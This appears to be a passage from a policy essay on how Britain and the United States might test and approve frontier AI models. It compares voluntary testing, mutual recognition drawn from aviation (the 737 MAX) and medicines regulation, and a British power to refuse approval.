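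On December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He said that if Britain made such rules alone, it could be cut off from technology developed overseas, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). His position and the October amendment are compatible if ministers want to investigate incidents without delaying model releases. UK AISI would then have something like the NTSB's job and would rely on other laws for enforcement.

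### Ball and Frazier's voluntary route

The American case for a voluntary institute rests partly on the limits of presidential power. In May 2026 Ball and Frazier looked for a law that would let the president order developers to submit models for vetting, and found no convincing one. They quickly dismissed the Communications Act of 1934 and a law on international economic emergencies. The Defense Production Act looked more promising, since President Biden had used it to make developers report their tests. But its main sections let the government put its own defense orders first and subsidize critical goods. Its information-gathering section lets officials inspect a company's books and premises, but Ball and Frazier doubted that it could force a company to hand over a model.

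Their alternative is a short period of voluntary testing, with help for likely victims if the tests reveal a serious hacking ability. The Commerce Department's institute would report that finding to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose director would decide whether a "specific significant incident" was likely to occur imminently. If so, the director could pay for the help from an existing emergency fund. CISA would have to keep the developer's information confidential, or developers would stop cooperating.

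This plan needs no new law, but it works only for dangers that defenders can address in a few weeks. That is enough time to patch software but not to prepare a population for a new virus. The legal trigger may also be hard to meet, since a powerful hacking model makes many attacks more likely without being evidence of a specific one.

Less than six weeks after Ball and Frazier published their article, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models under export control law, which the article did not cover. A president evidently has more power to stop a model than the article suggests, although stopping a model is different from running regular tests. The possibility of another such order also makes developers' agreements less voluntary.

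### Relying on another country's approval

Several governments could end up testing the same model, at great expense. Aviation authorities avoid most of this duplication by relying on one another. When Boeing wants to sell a new airliner in Europe, the FAA does most of the certification work because the aircraft was designed in the United States. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then validates the FAA's certificate by checking the features that are new, especially important to safety or subject to different European rules. It accepts the FAA's findings on the rest and issues its own certificate.

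EASA validated the 737 MAX in this way in 2017. After the second crash, in March 2019, China grounded the airplane within a day and EASA grounded it the day after that. The FAA, whose judgment both had relied on, grounded it a day after EASA.

EASA then insisted on approving Boeing's design changes itself and carried out its own wider review of the flight controls. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, but EASA waited until January 2021. EASA also let pilots cut off a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, which the FAA had not included in its procedures. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, said the agency would do more of its own safety assessments of American aircraft. Passenger flights on the MAX did not resume in China until January 2023.

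The authorities kept validating one another's certificates, but they checked more of the critical parts themselves. EASA could do that because it still issued its own certificate, employed its own engineers and had the right to refuse approval. A country that had accepted every FAA approval would have had no one able to judge whether Boeing's repairs were good enough.

Since January 2024, Britain's medicines regulator has had a fast procedure for drugs that regulators in the United States, the EU, Japan and a few other places have already approved. It aims to decide the simplest cases in 60 days, and it can still refuse approval.

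AI models would suit this kind of arrangement because the same weights run everywhere, so a good test in London is just as informative in Ottawa. Classified tests would be harder to share. Telecompaper reports that the government also wants to restrict information sharing under the cyber bill to partners in Europe and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. That would exclude Japan and South Korea.

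The larger obstacle is that no Western government yet issues approvals for AI that others could validate. Until one does, Britain could not copy its medicines procedure, which relies on foreign approvals, for AI. UK AISI has eight times the budget of its American counterpart, so it is more likely to do the tests that others rely on.

### What Britain would gain from a power to refuse

Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American, and the other leading developers are in the United States and China. If Britain refused to approve a model, the refusal would therefore usually keep the model from British users without stopping its development or its use elsewhere.

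For some harms, a British ban would be enough. Ritchie gives the example of a chatbot that a child can easily draw into sexual conversations. Keeping it out of Britain would make British children safer whatever other countries did. But a ban would do little about a model that helps someone make a pandemic virus, because the virus would cross the border. Ritchie disagrees with people who conclude that Britain should therefore welcome every model, so that it at least has the best tools for finding a cure. Making a killer virus is much easier than stopping one, Ritchie argues, and criminals in Britain would get the model as well.

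A regulator with the power to refuse can also make a foreign company change its product. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to their data being used in training. Those changes took little work, and a developer would be less willing to retrain a model or postpone a worldwide launch for one country.

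Reynolds's worry about losing access is reasonable. Britain's economy is about a fifth the size of the EU's, and Ritchie and colleagues accept that companies might leave the UK market rather than comply with rules they don't already follow. To reduce that risk, they propose starting with commitments companies have already made, such as those from the 2024 Seoul summit, and aligning with the EU's requirements. A developer that already tests its models for the European Commission would pay little more to satisfy a British regulator that accepted the same evidence.

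Ritchie sees the June 2026 export order as a failure of British sovereignty and another reason to create a regulator. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. But in June Britain lost access to models it wanted, and a regulator's power to refuse approval could not have restored it. That power might help a little in negotiations if Washington wanted Britain to approve something.

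Other proposals address that dependence more directly. Researchers at the University of Surrey advise governments to negotiate guarantees of access with one another rather than rely on commercial contracts. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) estimates that Britain hosts about 4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 percent. The Oxford researchers want Britain to build frontier models with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, though that would take years and a lot of money.

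In the meantime, the most useful power for Britain is probably to demand access for testing as a condition of selling a model there. This would burden developers much less than a delayed launch, so they would have little reason to leave the British market. UK AISI would no longer depend on their goodwill, and its warnings would help Britain prepare even for models that it couldn't keep out. A veto would still be useful for models whose main dangers are to their own users, and a separate regulator could hold it.
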